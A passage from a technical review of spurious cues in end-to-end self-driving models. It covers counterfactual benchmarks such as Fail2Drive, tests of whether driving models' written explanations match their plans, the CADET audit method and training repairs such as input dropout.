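- **Slowing and stopping** covers familiar hazards with a new look, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, or a car ahead that brakes with its lights off.
- **Steering round obstacles** includes unfamiliar objects, cars parked at odd angles and roadworks with parts missing.
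- **New behaviour** requires something the training data rarely show, such as waiting at a fully blocked road.

A scripted expert that knew the new scenarios completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them have a solution. The seven learned models did much worse:

| Model | Input | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
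| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object list | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

Mean success dropped from 63% to 48%, and the average relative fall was 22.8%. PlanT 2.0, the best learned model on the standard routes, had the largest drop.

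For the groups, Gerstenecker and colleagues concentrated on the four strongest models. They used a combined score, 2DS/(D + S), where D is the driving score and S the success rate. These are the changes in that score:

| Model | Irrelevant additions | Slowing and stopping | Steering round obstacles | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | +4.1% | −5.6% | −27.1% | −46.6% |
| SimLingo | −5.9% | −9.0% | −32.2% | −64.2% |
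| TransFuser++ | −2.2% | −7.8% | −30.6% | −43.9% |
| PlanT 2.0 | −13.7% | −6.2% | −44.4% | −59.7% |
| Average | −4.4% | −7.2% | −33.6% | −53.6% |

A paired test is also less informative for weaker models, because their starting scores are low. UniAD's score for steering round obstacles rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 points. If a model already fails most of the standard routes, its score can't fall much further when the scene changes. Results for a single class are also rough, because the 100 pairs are split among 17 classes, leaving only about six pairs in each.

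### Failures that point to a shortcut

Adding something irrelevant to the scene is the most direct test for a spurious cue, because the driving task stays the same. Most models passed, but PlanT 2.0 swerved for roadworks in an adjacent lane, much as it had in the earlier tests. It also swerved widely for a single mailbox on the centre line, presumably because a small object there resembles a cone. SimLingo slowed for the same roadworks and prepared to change lanes, but usually drove on.

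The scores understate these reactions. They count collisions and other infractions, so a needless swerve into an empty lane may not lower them. Average speed was more revealing, and fell by about 10% in both PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo.

The roadworks with missing parts provide the strongest evidence, because every remaining part was familiar from training and the lane was still blocked. When the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead. Its score fell from 33 to 0 without the sign, while SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. Because SimLingo has only a camera, Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++ had memorised how roadworks look to a laser scanner. But the two models differ in many other ways, and TransFuser++ was already failing most of these routes.

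Another class replaced an emergency vehicle that ignores the right of way with an ordinary car. Collisions increased for SimLingo and PlanT 2.0. Ordinary cars were common in both models' training data, but in standard CARLA only emergency vehicles cut across in this way. The models had learned to use the vehicle's type as a cue for yielding, although its movement should have been enough.

### Failures that may be ignorance

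A model can also fail because it has never seen the object or never learned the manoeuvre. On routes with unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, the four strongest models scored between 11 and 23. In one case, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s laser data, but the model detected no object there. It may have been relying on cones as a cue, or it may not have recognised the obstacle. The animal routes look more like a recognition problem. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to detect deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat human, than pigs and crocodiles.

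The largest falls in score, in the new-behaviour group, are the hardest to interpret. For three of its four classes, the standard route has no obstacle, so the test compares driving down an open street with solving a problem that the expert never demonstrated. For example, all four models scored close to 100 on an open road and 0 when a wall blocked it. The wall was usually printed with a life-size photograph of a street, which might fool a human too, at least briefly.

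However, not all of these failures came from poor perception. On one fully blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed.

Even a nearly correct response can lower the score. When stickers or snow covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%. It still stopped for the signs, but too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

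One way to tell whether a model relies on a shortcut or can't handle an object at all is to vary the object and the suspected cue independently. An engineer could block the lane with hay bales, first alone and then with the usual cones in front. If the car goes round the bales only when the cones are there, it can perform the manoeuvre but needs the cones to trigger it. If it hits the bales both times, the next step is to check whether its perception output contains an obstacle. A third scene, with cones beside an empty lane, would show whether the cones alone trigger the manoeuvre. Fail2Drive's software lets users build such scenes, though the published results don't include this comparison.

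In a closed-loop pair, once the car reacts differently on one route, the traffic around it also changes, and the two scenes no longer differ in only one respect. The first second or two of the response is therefore often more useful for diagnosis than the final score.

### Editing real camera images

To change a scene in a recording of a real street, engineers have to edit the image itself, and the network may react to traces of the edit. Older tests often blacked out an object. *What Do They See?* (2026) argues for replacing the object with realistic background instead, to avoid the disturbance a black patch can cause.

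Modern image editors can change either the parts of a scene that matter for driving or the background. *SparseWAM* (2026) describes 400 pairs of NAVSIM images for each of four edits. Two edits are relevant to driving (removing the car ahead and adding a pedestrian), and two change the background (night and rain). A background edit may still justify a change in speed, since a careful driver may slow down in the rain, but the route should stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) restricts its editor to one change per image from a list of ten, such as turning a green light red.

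These editors can fail without any obvious sign. Two people checked each *SparseWAM* image to make sure the edit was complete, the road and other road users had not changed, and the result looked real. Removing an object is easier than adding one. *TrafficImag* (2026) reports that, in tests with roadside cameras, one leading editor succeeded in 90.0% of removals but only 76.7% of insertions, and other editors showed similar gaps. If a driving model reacts weakly to an added pedestrian, the reason may therefore be that the pedestrian was less convincing.

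An object also leaves traces outside its outline, such as shadows and reflections. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) chose a tool that removes these along with the object, after five people rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average. They discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glow of a tail light after the car was removed.

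The image edits left the record of the car's own motion unchanged. As with the blind baselines, that record can show that the driver was already braking, so a model may keep slowing down after the car ahead is removed from the images. Choosing moments before the driver reacts would avoid this problem.

Even an edit that looks perfect to people may look odd to a network. A sham edit can help to measure this. Suppose that removing a row of trees shifts the planned path by 0.40 metres, and that using the same tool to replace the trees with similar ones shifts it by 0.30 metres. Then at most about 0.10 metres of the shift reflects the absence of trees, and the rest probably comes from the editing. (These numbers are invented.)

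### Whether stated reasons match the cause

Some recent driving models write a short explanation before they plan, for example that they will slow down because a pedestrian is crossing. They build on vision-language models, which learn from both images and text. Reliable explanations would make spurious cues much easier to find. Counterfactual tests can check whether the explanations are reliable by changing either the scene or the text.

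*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* changes the scene. The researchers fine-tuned five general vision-language models on dashcam videos, some of which lead up to an accident. Each model described what happened and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going. A second version of each model first answered a what-if question, such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal. The question was meant to make the model reason about causes.

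The researchers then masked one thing in the frames before the collision and counted how often the decision changed. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | What-if step | Cause of accident masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | No | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| InternVL2-2B | Yes | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
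| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | No | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | Yes | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

People who did the same task changed their decisions mostly when the cause disappeared. What the mask covered made little difference to the models, with or without the what-if step.

What-if training made the models brake more often. On ordinary videos without an accident, three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with this training chose to stop or slow down 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 12% to 25% for the versions without it. Such a model will brake for more real dangers simply because it brakes more often.

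The masking result is good evidence that the decisions did not depend specifically on the cause, but it is less clear what they did depend on. A change rate of over 40% after masking some background suggests that the decisions were already unstable, and a second run on the unmasked video would show how unstable. The models were also fairly small and trained for this experiment, so deployed driving systems may behave differently.

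Manalu and colleagues tested four driving models. For three of them, they removed from the scene the object cited as the reason in the model's explanation. The new explanations no longer mentioned that object, so the text did respond to the scene, but the new path did not always match the new explanation.

They also changed the text while keeping the images the same. The model wrote its explanation, the researchers replaced it with an edited one, and the model planned from that. Any rewording can disturb the output a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

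effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path),

where D is the average distance between two paths. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

In AutoVLA and ORION, edits that changed the text's meaning moved the path, on average, by only 3% as much as blanking every camera did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved it by 16%, so the presence of some text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 was more sensitive to meaning, at 14% to 19%. These percentages may understate the text's importance, because blanking every camera is a drastic change, while passing a van on the left instead of the right may change the path by only a couple of metres.

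AutoVLA's explanations can match its path while having little effect on it. On one dataset, the path matched the explanation in 187 of the 202 cases where the explanation gave a move to the left or right. But rewriting the stated decision moved the path by only 0.20 metres more than a paraphrase did, compared with 2.37 metres for blanking the cameras. The explanation and the path probably agree because both come from the same images, just as a brake light and braking both come from the driver pressing the pedal.

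Neither Alpamayo model reliably drove in its stated direction. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. The measure may slightly undercount matches for small manoeuvres, since a car that edges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started.

Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models about causes in nuScenes scenes. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The share of correct answers had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths (−0.1). With only 13 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, but a model that answers well does not necessarily drive well. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths and came seventh on the questions.

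The text can still affect how a car drives. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang et al., 2026) ran SimLingo on all Bench2Drive routes with and without its written explanations. The explanations improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. On the Fail2Drive routes where pedestrians walk along the lane, SimLingo's text often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and SimLingo hit the pedestrians in 87% of runs.

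## Deciding whether a dependence is spurious or a real use of the road

A counterfactual test can show that a model's plan changes when an object disappears, but an engineer still has to decide whether the plan should have changed. The strength of the dependence isn't enough to decide this, because a flawed plan may depend as strongly on a mailbox as any sound plan does on the car ahead.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formally define the goal in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be something that should not matter, such as the presence of a mailbox, and let X(z) be the input the model would have received with Z set to z and all else unchanged. A model f is invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. The definition works for any Z, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether a mailbox, a parked bus or a wet road should matter.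 Veitch and colleagues leave that choice to the analyst's judgement of the particular problem.

### Why stability across weather or towns does not settle it

One popular criterion is stability. Driving datasets usually cover several environments, such as towns or kinds of weather, and a cue looks suspect if its link with the right action varies between them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows. If cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable, so a network should ignore the grass.

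The criterion has a sound basis. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way even when other things change. A numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues can stand for the dashboard brake light. Suppose the urgency of the scene, U, has variance σ². The driver's braking is B = U + noise, also with variance σ², and a dashboard reading is D = B + noise with variance 1. These are the least-squares weights for predicting B in two environments:

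| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency only | 1 | 1 |
| Dashboard only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 on urgency, 0.91 on dashboard | 0.05 on urgency, 0.95 on dashboard |

Only the rule that uses the real cause is the same in both environments, so here the stability test gives the right answer.

If σ² had been 10 everywhere, all three rules would have looked stable. A mailbox that stands near the expert's braking points in every recorded town and in all weather would pass a stability test for the same reason. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method accepts only the inputs common to every set that passes, and with identical environments there may be no such inputs.

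More environments help, but a camera model might need a great many. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a method meant to make networks use only stable features. They proved that, in a simplified linear model, the method succeeds if there are more environments than unstable features and otherwise keeps some of the unstable ones. An image could contain thousands of unstable features, while a dataset may cover a dozen towns. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that a version of the method can miss the stable rule even with infinitely many environments.

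A genuine response can also fail the test because it changes with the conditions. Stopping distances in the wet are at least double those on dry roads, according to *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* in the Highway Code, the official advice for British drivers. A sound model should therefore respond to the car ahead from further away in the rain. That model looks unstable if the test measures how much the car ahead affects the plan, because the effect differs between wet and dry roads.

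Peters and colleagues assume that the environment does not change how the outcome depends on its causes, so their theory does not cover this case. Adding wetness to the list of causes would restore stability, since the right response to a given gap, speed and road surface is much the same in every town. But the engineer would have to know beforehand that wetness matters and that, say, sunlight on a billboard doesn't, which is what the stability test was supposed to establish.

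Ordinary recordings are also limited as a test of whether a model depends on a cue. Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that an invariant model must show in such data. In one common case, its outputs should have the same distribution with and without the cue. A model can show this pattern and still depend on the cue. In driving, a sound model may also fail to show it, just as the expert in the earlier example ignored the shopfront but still braked more often when it was in view.

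### How CADET scores a dependence

Guo and colleagues at the carmaker Geely use scene geometry as the outside information. Their audit method, CADET, combines a model's reliance on an object with an estimate of whether that object could physically affect the car. It does not require retraining the model.

CADET works on planners that represent a scene as queries. Each query is a list of numbers that describes one detected object or piece of map. Let Q be the set of queries, e the ego status and f(Q, e) the planned path. The reliance on object i is the change in the path when a neutral query replaces that object's query:

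r_i = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖

Dividing by the largest value in the frame gives the object's influence, Ĩ_i = r_i / max_j r_j, which lies between 0 and 1. The plausibility score is

ρ_i = c_i · max(π_i, τ_i) · ω_i,

where

- c_i is the detector's confidence in the object;
- π_i is the overlap between the corridor the car can drive through and the object, including the object's predicted movement over a short time;
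- τ_i is 1 − (time to collision) / T_max, limited to the range from 0 to 1, so it is zero for an object that is not on course to meet the car;
- ω_i is a weight for the type of object, with higher values for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

The final score is high when the planner relies on something implausible:

PCR_i = Ĩ_i · (1 − ρ_i) · (1 + λσ_i)

Here σ_i measures how much the object's influence varies between environments, and λ sets the weight given to that variation. To avoid flagging real hazards, a hard gate then resets the score to zero for any object with ρ of at least 0.6. CADET flags an object if its score exceeds 0.5.

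These are the scores for average objects in the researchers' synthetic test, with λσ set to zero:

| Object | Ĩ | ρ | Ĩ(1 − ρ) | After the gate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Lead or merging vehicle | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0 | No |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0 | No |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |

If we ranked objects only by their influence on the planner, the mailbox would come just above the vehicle and we would flag both. We also could not separate the mailbox from the tree by plausibility alone, even though the tree does not affect the planner.

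The λσ term reintroduces the stability test in a smaller role. An object with Ĩ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4 scores 0.48, just under the threshold, and a λσ of 0.1 raises this to 0.53. This increase can expose a cue that looks physically plausible but affects the plan only in sunshine. It could also flag a pedestrian near the kerb for whom the planner rightly slows more at night, because the gate does not protect objects below 0.6.

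### A test with planted shortcuts

Real recordings don't show which dependencies are spurious, so Guo and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark called SpurGen. Its 400 simple scenes are divided among sunshine, rain and night, and contain a total of 1,781 vehicles, pedestrians, trees, mailboxes and billboards.

The planner is a programmed stand-in for a trained network. It brakes for real hazards and takes extra care with pedestrians at night and with merging vehicles in the rain. The researchers also planted two shortcuts that make it brake for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine.

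The table compares four ways of flagging the planted dependencies. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were correct, recall is the share of planted dependencies found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Criterion | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical plausibility alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Stability across environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
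| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The stability criterion found the billboards but failed in both of the ways described above. It missed the mailboxes because they affected the planner in all conditions, and it flagged pedestrians and merging vehicles because the planner's response to them varied, as it should.

CADET's remaining errors were mostly weak dependencies and objects near the edge of the lane. Its F1 stayed at 0.90 under the heaviest simulated sensor noise but varied more between planners, from 0.61 for one that relied weakly on the shortcuts to 0.96 for one that relied on them heavily. The λσ term contributed nothing here because the audit used single frames, which don't show how an object's influence varies between environments. In a separate test on 2,000 artificial objects with assigned scores, adding the term raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.89.

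These results are good evidence that the two main signals work better together than apart. They are weaker evidence that CADET would find the shortcuts of a trained network, because the planted shortcuts suit its plausibility score so well. The planted mailboxes and billboards stand still beside the road and hide nobody. SpurGen has no stationary roadside object that should make a careful driver slow down, so tests on it could not show whether the plausibility score is too narrow.

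### Masking, and a stability score that a repair passes by construction

CADET can also delete the flagged queries while the car is driving and plan again without them, which Guo and colleagues call test-time causal masking. In one SpurGen scene, the planner braked for three irrelevant objects and planned to travel 23.0 metres. With those objects masked, it planned to travel 35.9 metres along a clear lane.

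The researchers chose this scene after excluding those in which the masked plan would have reached a road user in the lane. The excluded scenes suggest that needless braking for a mailbox sometimes made up for too little braking for a real hazard. In those cases, masking would remove a spurious dependence but make the car less safe.

To test whether masking works, one could delete every object with a low ρ and check that the plan stays the same. Guo and colleagues warn that this test can be worthless. If the repair has already masked every object with a low ρ, the test deletes the same objects again, so the plan cannot change. The repair then scores a perfect 1.00 whether or not ρ was right about any of them.

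Their alternative is to add a new irrelevant object, run the audit and the masking again, and compare the plans with and without it. They also recorded how often the plan moved in the right direction after a relevant change, such as a lead vehicle braking. These are the results for the standard SpurGen planner:

| Objects masked | Stability, deleting low-ρ objects | Stability, adding an object | Right response to a relevant change | Share of objects masked |
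|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.82 | 69% | 0% |
| All with low ρ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 69% | 67% |
| All with high influence | 0.98 | 0.97 | 17% | 38% |
| Flagged by CADET | 0.98 | 0.97 | 69% | 13% |

Masking all the influential objects made the planner as stable as CADET did, but ruined its response to real hazards. A stability score therefore means little without a test of how the planner responds to changes that should affect its driving.

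Adding an object does not fully remove the circularity. The researchers place the new object well to the side of the car's path, where ρ is close to zero, so a rule that masks everything with a low ρ will mask the new object too. That probably explains the 0.99 in the second row. For a fully independent test, someone would need to choose the irrelevant objects without using distance from the path, because ρ is partly calculated from that distance.

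### The audit of a real planner

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a published camera-based planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Removing a plausible agent (a detected road user or other object with a ρ of at least 0.6) changed the planned path by 4.6% on average, about 9.5 times as much as the 0.5% for an implausible one (ρ below 0.2). However, the most influential implausible agent in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical plausible agent.

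The first result suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to the right region of the road. But the audit had no labels for which agents mattered, so "causal" and "irrelevant" here mean only a high or low ρ.

The second result is harder to interpret because it compares a maximum with an average. Each frame contained roughly forty implausible agents, and the largest of forty small, noisy effects can easily match the average effect of the plausible agents. There were also few plausible agents, only 64 in one of the researchers' analyses.

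Another problem is that Ĩ is scaled so that the most influential object scores 1, however small its effect. On an otherwise empty street, that object might be a parked car that shifts the path by a centimetre, and CADET would still flag it. The count of 1.63 flagged agents per frame therefore doesn't show how many noticeably affected the driving. The team also cleared the planner's memory before each frame, so the planner may behave differently in continuous driving.

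Masking the flagged agents raised the average distance from the recorded path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate from 0.00% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that distance from the recorded path does not reflect changes in reliance on spurious cues. Earlier results on nuScenes support that view, but a change of under 0.1 metres could also mean that the flagged agents hardly influenced the plan. The stability score rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, even on the version that favours the repair.

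### Objects off the path that matter

The Highway Code's chapter *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)* tells drivers to go slowly past bus stops, parked vehicles and especially ice cream vans, because people may step out. These can therefore be relevant to driving even when they are not in the car's path.

A bus parked beside the lane does not overlap the corridor and is not on course for a collision, so its ρ is close to zero. If a planner sensibly slows for it and Ĩ is 0.8, CADET scores the bus at about 0.8 and flags it. Test-time masking would then delete the bus, and the car might pass at full speed. A child behind the bus would have no query, because the bus hides the child from the detector. The hard gate would not protect the bus, because it protects only objects with a ρ high enough to count as plausible.

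The predicted movement of a ball rolling towards the road may raise ρ, but the bigger danger is the child who may follow the ball. If the detector has no category for balls, there may be no query to audit.

Stationary cars can also show where the road runs. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict the recording car's movement from a map and a list of road users. When they deleted road users that people had judged irrelevant, some predictions no longer followed the road. They suggest that the models had partly inferred the drivable area from other vehicles instead of the map. Relying on other vehicles in this way is risky when an accurate map is available, but a row of parked cars can be a useful guide on an unmarked street.

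The human judgements in that study are a partial substitute for ground truth. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user who might influence the driver. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it. On average, 13% of road users were relevant. Of those, 24% were marked by just one person, so people often disagree about borderline cases.

Removing all the others changed the models' prediction errors by an average of 25% to 38% of the original error, counting both increases and decreases as changes. The average error changed little, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres in one model, because predictions improved in 43% of scenes. This is evidence that an average distance can hide a real dependence, and it is stronger evidence than CADET's masking result.

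Human labels can miss indirect influence. Roelofs and colleagues did not expect labellers to trace chains of influence, such as the first car in a queue braking and eventually making the fifth one brake. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) found that such chains matter, using a simulator of walking crowds in which they could remove one person, rerun the scene and measure the true effect on someone else.

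In a study of simulated pedestrians, prediction models estimated the effect of removing an irrelevant person fairly well. Their errors were about ten times larger for people who did matter, and they tended to underestimate the effect, especially when it passed through a third person. An audit that looks only for excessive reliance would miss this weakness. The size of the problem may differ in real traffic.

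A model's low reliance on an object therefore does not prove that the object is irrelevant. Removing objects one at a time can also hide a real cause, as with the two lane markings that carried the same information. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2020) describes a car waiting behind another at a red light. Removing the car in front may not change the plan, because the light is still red. In the simulated crowds, removing more than two people together often changed the outcome, even when removing each of them alone did not.

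### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines reliance, plausibility and the response to relevant change. It uses a score like ρ to choose what to examine first, and experiments to decide whether a dependence is spurious.

1. **Measure reliance in physical units.** Record the change in metres of path or metres per second, and compare it with the model's run-to-run variation and the effect of a sham edit. Remove related objects together as well as singly.
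2. **List the ways in which the cue could matter on other roads.** It might enter the car's path, hide someone, signal a rule, show where the road runs or influence another road user. Two people should do this separately, before they see the reliance results.
3. **Rule out the legitimate reason but keep the cue.** For a parked bus, add a high fence between the bus and the road, so that nobody can step out. A sound response should shrink.
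4. **Add a real hazard without the cue.** Put a pedestrian in the road with no bus nearby, and check that the car brakes in time.
5. **Repeat the tests in other weather and towns.** The size of a sound response may vary for a good reason, such as a wet road. If nobody can name the reason, go back to the second step.

Suppose a model slows by 4 m/s beside a parked bus. If it slows by only 0.5 m/s when the fence is there, it is probably treating the bus as a place where someone could be hidden. If it still slows by 4 m/s, it is responding to the bus itself. The fence could also have its own effect, so the engineer should also test the fence without the bus.

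| Reliance on the cue | Legitimate reason | Response when that reason is ruled out | Response to a real hazard without the cue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Shrinks | Sound | Keep the dependence |
| High | Yes | Stays the same | Sound | Spurious use of a relevant object; repair it |
| High | None found | Not applicable | Sound | Probably spurious; repair it and keep testing hazards |
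| High | Any | Any | Weak | The cue may be replacing the road; teach the missing response before removing the cue |
| Low | Yes | Not applicable | Any | Test for redundant causes, then for a missed hazard |
| Low | None found | Not applicable | Sound | No action |

The fourth row covers the danger in the SpurGen scenes where masking showed that the planner braked too little for a real hazard. If a planner slows for mailboxes and barely reacts to pedestrians, correcting only its response to mailboxes may make it more dangerous.

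Some cases will remain unclear. In one of their synthetic tests, Guo and colleagues left objects near the edge of the lane in place so that they would not penalise a planner for responding to something that might matter. The same rule makes sense for masking in a moving car, because wrongly masking a bus that hides a child is usually a much worse mistake than slowing for a mailbox.

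## Removing a spurious dependence and testing the repair

The right repair depends on whether the planner has a legitimate use for the cue. If it has none, as with the sky in a lane-keeping camera, the engineer can permanently remove the cue from the input. Speed and target points are harder because the planner also has legitimate uses for them, so repairs keep them available but are meant to stop the network from using them in place of the road. When the cue comes from the scenery or the expert's habits, the engineer usually has to change the recordings or the labels.

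Masking flagged objects while the car is driving, as CADET does, leaves the network itself unchanged. The methods below retrain it.

### Hiding the cue in some training examples

Input dropout hides a chosen input in a random subset of the training examples, so the network has to predict the expert's action without it. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) applied it to the car's past positions, which were an input to their planner. They were concerned that the planner might learn to stop at a stop sign only when these positions showed the car already slowing down. In half of the examples, they removed the past positions and kept only the current one.

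The resulting planner handled stop signs and red lights well in 20 simulated scenarios of each kind. However, every tested version included the dropout, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, made that comparison. They used nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving with its own closed-loop simulator. Their planners received a map and a list of detected objects instead of camera images. The dropout hid the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle at random, but never its position or heading. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

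| What the planner received about its own motion | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 |
| Position, heading, speed, acceleration, steering angle | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| The same, with dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 |
| Position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 |

Dropout gave the best closed-loop score but slightly lowered the open-loop score. On a harder set of scenes in which other cars reacted to the planner, dropout raised the score from 59.0 to 61.7, but the planner given only position and heading scored 63.1.

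Input dropout does not rule out the shortcut. A network can often detect when an input is missing, so it could learn to use the scene in those examples and keep copying from the input in the others. On the road the input is always present, so the network would copy. Dropout presumably helps anyway because the two rules share most of the network's weights.

An engineer should test whether the network still relies on the shortcut by changing the input rather than hiding it, because dropout already sometimes hid the input during training. When Cheng and colleagues raised the steering-angle input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians (about 9 to 29 degrees) in one left turn, the ordinary planner's path went off the road. The planner trained with dropout was less sensitive to the change.

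### Removing traces of the last action

Hiding an input is not enough if the same information also arrives by another route, as when two successive observations reveal the last action. In their 2020 paper on copycat imitators, Wen and colleagues therefore tried to remove that action from the network's internal features. Their method trains three networks together:

1. An encoder E turns the current and previous observations into a list of features, e_t.
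2. A decoder F uses the features to predict the expert's current action, a_t.
3. An adversary D tries to work out the expert's previous action, a_{t−1}. It receives the features and also the correct current action.

The training objective is

min over E and F, max over D: error(F(e_t), a_t) − α · error(D(e_t, a_t), a_{t−1}).

D learns to predict the previous action as accurately as possible. E and F learn to predict the current action while making D's predictions less accurate, and α sets the weight of this second objective.

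The adversary D receives the current action a_t so that E is not trained to remove information needed to predict that action. Successive actions are usually the same, so features with no trace of the previous action could hardly predict the current one. If the driver has been braking for a second, D can predict the previous action from a_t alone, and removing the braking information from the features would not make that prediction worse. When braking has just started, a_t suggests the wrong previous action. D can correct the error only if the features show that the brake was off a moment ago, so E learns to remove that information.

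Wen and colleagues also added noise to the features and penalised the amount of information they carried. These are the average rewards in the six simulated robot tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | Ordinary training | Dropout on the earlier observation | Adversary and noise | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
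| Ant | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |

The adversarial method beat ordinary training in all six tasks, though it fell far short of the expert in some. Dropout did worse than ordinary training in five.

To check directly that the information had been removed, Wen and colleagues also trained a new network to recover the hopping robot's previous action from the features and the current action. Its mean squared error was 0.0004 with the ordinary features and 0.0060 with features trained against the adversary but without the noise. A network that received only the current action had an error of 0.0050, so the repaired features no longer helped to recover the previous action.

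The method requires the engineer to know beforehand which information to remove. Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement when the observations were images, which is a more serious limit for driving.

### Adding speed and target points late

Another approach is to withhold the tempting inputs until the network has learned to manage without them. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a recipe of this kind from a research group that works on autonomous driving. The model is a version of TransFuser that uses only a front camera, and its training has three stages:

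1. In pretraining, the network learns to locate objects and label a map of the surroundings. It receives neither speed nor target points.
2. In midtraining, KE:SAI attaches a planner that receives the car's speed. It learns to drive without target points.
3. In posttraining, the planner also receives target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. The part of the network that processes images stays frozen.

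During the last stage, the recipe drops each of the three target points with a probability of 0.91. All three are missing in about 75% of the examples (0.91³), so the planner still has to drive mostly from the images.

Training without target points causes a problem at forks, where the human driver might have taken either road. A network that minimises its average error would aim between the two. KE:SAI therefore used a diffusion planner, which generates a path from random noise and can learn both options while choosing one at a time.

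With the same amount of computing, training in this order worked better than supplying target points from the start. All of the training took less than a day on eight graphics processors and used about 1,800 hours of public recordings. In the AlpaSim closed-loop simulator, the resulting model outperformed Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA had trained on 80,000 hours. KE:SAI also published a log of more than 50 experiments, including failures.

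These results are strong for the recipe as a whole, but we can't tell from driving scores alone how much the planner still relies on each cue. In the second stage, assuming the car continues at its current speed still predicts the human's path well. Good image features also don't guarantee that the planner uses them. The original TransFuser drew an accurate map but planned a path into the wrong lane. The model also receives an image from one second earlier, which helps it judge how other cars are moving but also reveals its own recent motion.

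If the heavy dropout removes each point independently, all three appear together in only 0.09³ of the examples, or about one in 1,400. A test of this planner should therefore include scenes with all three points, with some of the points beside the road or behind an obstacle.

### Separating the car's motion from the scene

VAD, the camera-based planner from earlier sections, mixes ego status into its map of the surroundings before it detects objects. Tang and colleagues argued in 2025 that this early mixing is the main source of the shortcut, and built AdaptiveAD to prevent it.

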